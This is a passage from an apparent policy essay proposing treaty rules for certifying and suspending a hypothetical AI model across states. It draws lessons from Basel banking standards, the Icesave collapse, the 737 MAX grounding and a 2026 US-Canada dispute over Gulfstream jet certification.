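The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, set minimum standards in 1992. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise an international bank's whole business. Both the home and host authorities should consent before the bank opens an office abroad, and the home authority should be able to get information from that office. A host authority that decides a bank doesn't meet the standards may restrict the bank's operations or keep it out. In 1995, the EU required banks to have their head office in the member state where they are registered.

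These rules put one authority in charge but couldn't guarantee that it was strong enough. By 2008, the assets of Iceland's three largest banks were several times the size of the country's economy. One of them, Landsbanki, was supervised mainly by Icelandic officials but had attracted about 300,000 British savers through an online account called Icesave. When it failed that October, Britain froze its assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. A host state that fears serious harm will look for some way to act, so a treaty should provide one with clear limits.

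### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Other countries overruled the American aviation authorities in 2019, even though those authorities had more power than Ireland's or Luxembourg's. On 10 March, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The next day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration told other regulators that it still considered the MAX airworthy.

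But other states did not need American permission to stop the flights. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU did so on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two crashed flights had behaved alike, and the United States acted a few hours later.

China and the FAA had much the same evidence on 11 March, because nobody had yet read the Ethiopian flight recorders. China treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as enough reason to ground it until someone showed that it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence of a common fault first. China's caution turned out to be right, though the United States and China were in a trade war at the time, and American officials could reasonably have wondered about Chinese motives.

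Regulators also disagreed about when to end the grounding:

- The FAA approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020.
- Canada and the EU did their own reviews and let it return in January 2021. Both added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning.
- China's regulator gave its approval in December 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

Because the FAA had missed the original flaw, other regulators had good reason to check the repair themselves. Similarly, if A certified M and M then helped someone make a weapon, E would be unlikely to accept A's word that the developer had fixed M.

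Grounding an aircraft protects a country's people better than suspending M would. When Britain closed its airspace to the MAX, no MAX could crash on a British town, but suspending M in E wouldn't stop an attacker in D from using it against people in E. A state that suspends a model for safety reasons therefore needs other states to consider its evidence quickly.

### The Gulfstream dispute of 2026

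The United States and Canada spent much of 2026 arguing about business jets. Once an aircraft's home authority has certified it, authorities in other countries usually validate that decision, but they may refuse or ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). Canada had not yet validated four models from the American company Gulfstream. The applications for the G500 and G600 had been pending for about six years, and Gulfstream had applied for the G700 and G800 in 2024 (Business Jet Traveler, *Gulfstream G500/600 and G700/800 Get Transport Canada Nods*).

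On 29 January, President Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from new Canadian-made aircraft, including jets from Gulfstream's rival Bombardier, and to put a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft (Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026)). The White House said the next day that aircraft already in service would keep their certification, according to AVBrief's *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*.

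The technical dispute was about ice in the fuel system. The FAA had temporarily exempted the G700 and G800 from some of its icing rules, on condition that Gulfstream show full compliance by the end of 2026 (JustHelicopters' *FAA extends Gulfstream G700 G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026*). John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada worried about fuel freezing in all four models. He said Canada tended to rubber-stamp FAA-certified aircraft before the MAX crashes but looked at them much more closely afterwards.

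The two regulators may well have agreed about what the tests had shown so far. The FAA was willing to let the jets fly while Gulfstream finished its tests, but Canada apparently wanted the results first. An exemption granted in 2024 can't fully explain the long wait for the G500 and G600, and Gradek also mentions a shortage of experienced staff.

Canada approved all four models in February, within four weeks of the threat. Gradek links the approvals to Trump's announcement, but the transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that politics influenced them. The timing suggests that the threat at least hurried the decision. It may not have changed the result, but passengers can't tell, which makes the Canadian certificate less valuable.

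The approvals ended the dispute only briefly. After trade talks collapsed in August, Trump threatened to ban sales of Bombardier aircraft unless the company built them in the United States (Associated Press, *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint*, 2026). He dropped the threat in October, citing the company's workers in Kansas, where a Republican senator was facing a difficult election. The administration had taken no action against Bombardier (Reuters, *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs*, 2026). The FAA had already approved Bombardier's jets, so it wasn't clear how Trump could have kept them from American buyers.

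AI certificates would be open to the same kind of bargaining. If E questioned M, A could threaten the certification of E's own models or aircraft. E might then approve M without being convinced it was safe.

### Rules for disputes over Model M

Suppose a treaty gives each model one state as its lead certifier. The developer would have to declare where it trains the model, where it hosts it and who approves its release. The lead would be responsible for checking the whole chain, which would close the gap BCCI used. If two states claimed the lead, or neither wanted it, a standing panel would choose one within a week.

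Other states could object to the lead's draft decision. The panel would then appoint three certifiers that hadn't worked on the original assessment and didn't all use the same methods. Giving every state a veto would be unworkable, because requiring ten certifiers as accurate as those in the earlier example to agree would block a safe model 65 percent of the time.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lead certifier circulates its draft decision, the test logs and the exact version of M |
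| 14 | Deadline for objections, each of which must state a disputed finding or a different limit |
| 28 | The three certifiers finish retesting M and record their findings separately |
| 35 | They exchange results and vote |

Thirty-five days is nearly a fifth of the time M might be on sale, but much shorter than the eight months in the WhatsApp case. It might be too short for a new uplift study with volunteers. If so, the certifiers would have to either rely on the lead's study and rerun only the automated tests, or ask for one extension.

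The panel would handle an objection according to the type of conflict. If the states disagreed about a finding, two of the three votes would settle it. If they disagreed about acceptable risk, each state would apply its own limit to sales at home, as long as it published the limit in advance and applied it to its own developers. If the decisions came at different times, the lead would have to reconsider its certificate within 14 days of receiving the newer evidence.

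Contradictory orders need a different rule. As suggested earlier, a home state could delay foreign tests for a fixed period but not forbid them. Until the panel ruled, neither state could punish the developer for obeying the other. If A still refused to allow the tests, other states would no longer have to accept its certificate for M. A could accept that if most of M's revenue came from its home market, but the developer would have a strong reason to complain to its own government.

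The treaty must also provide for the weeks before the vote. Nobody could sell M before day 14. If E had objected by then, the developer could start selling access in states that accepted the lead's draft, but not in E. Those early sales would be allowed because the developer can switch off a hosted model if the panel later rejects it. It can't recall published weights, so an open-weight release would have to wait for the vote, and all three certifiers would have to approve it. If the earlier error rates are right, requiring all three approvals would block more than a quarter of safe releases, although the developer could still sell access to those models.

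If the panel missed its deadline, the lead's decision would stand for hosted access, and the weights would stay unpublished. Without such a default, a government could get its way by delaying.

Once M was on sale, any state could suspend it at home. European data protection law, the Basel standards and aviation practice all allow this, and the events of 2008 and 2019 suggest that governments would do it anyway. The 60-day limit suggested earlier would apply, and the state would have to send its evidence to the lead certifier within three days. It could not suspend a model in retaliation for a decision about another product, so the threats against Bombardier would have broken the treaty.

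The treaty would also need a way to stop M in other states. If two of the three certifiers on M's panel confirmed the danger, the developer would have to pause M everywhere until the panel voted again. If the certifiers' tests were independent, this rule would pause a safe model about 3 percent of the time. The certifiers would need to stay on call and keep access to a version without safeguards, which would increase the cost and the risk of theft.

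A pause would still depend on the states that control the developer and its data centers. If A refused to enforce it, B and D could shut down the copies they host and E could block sales, but the developer could keep running M in A.
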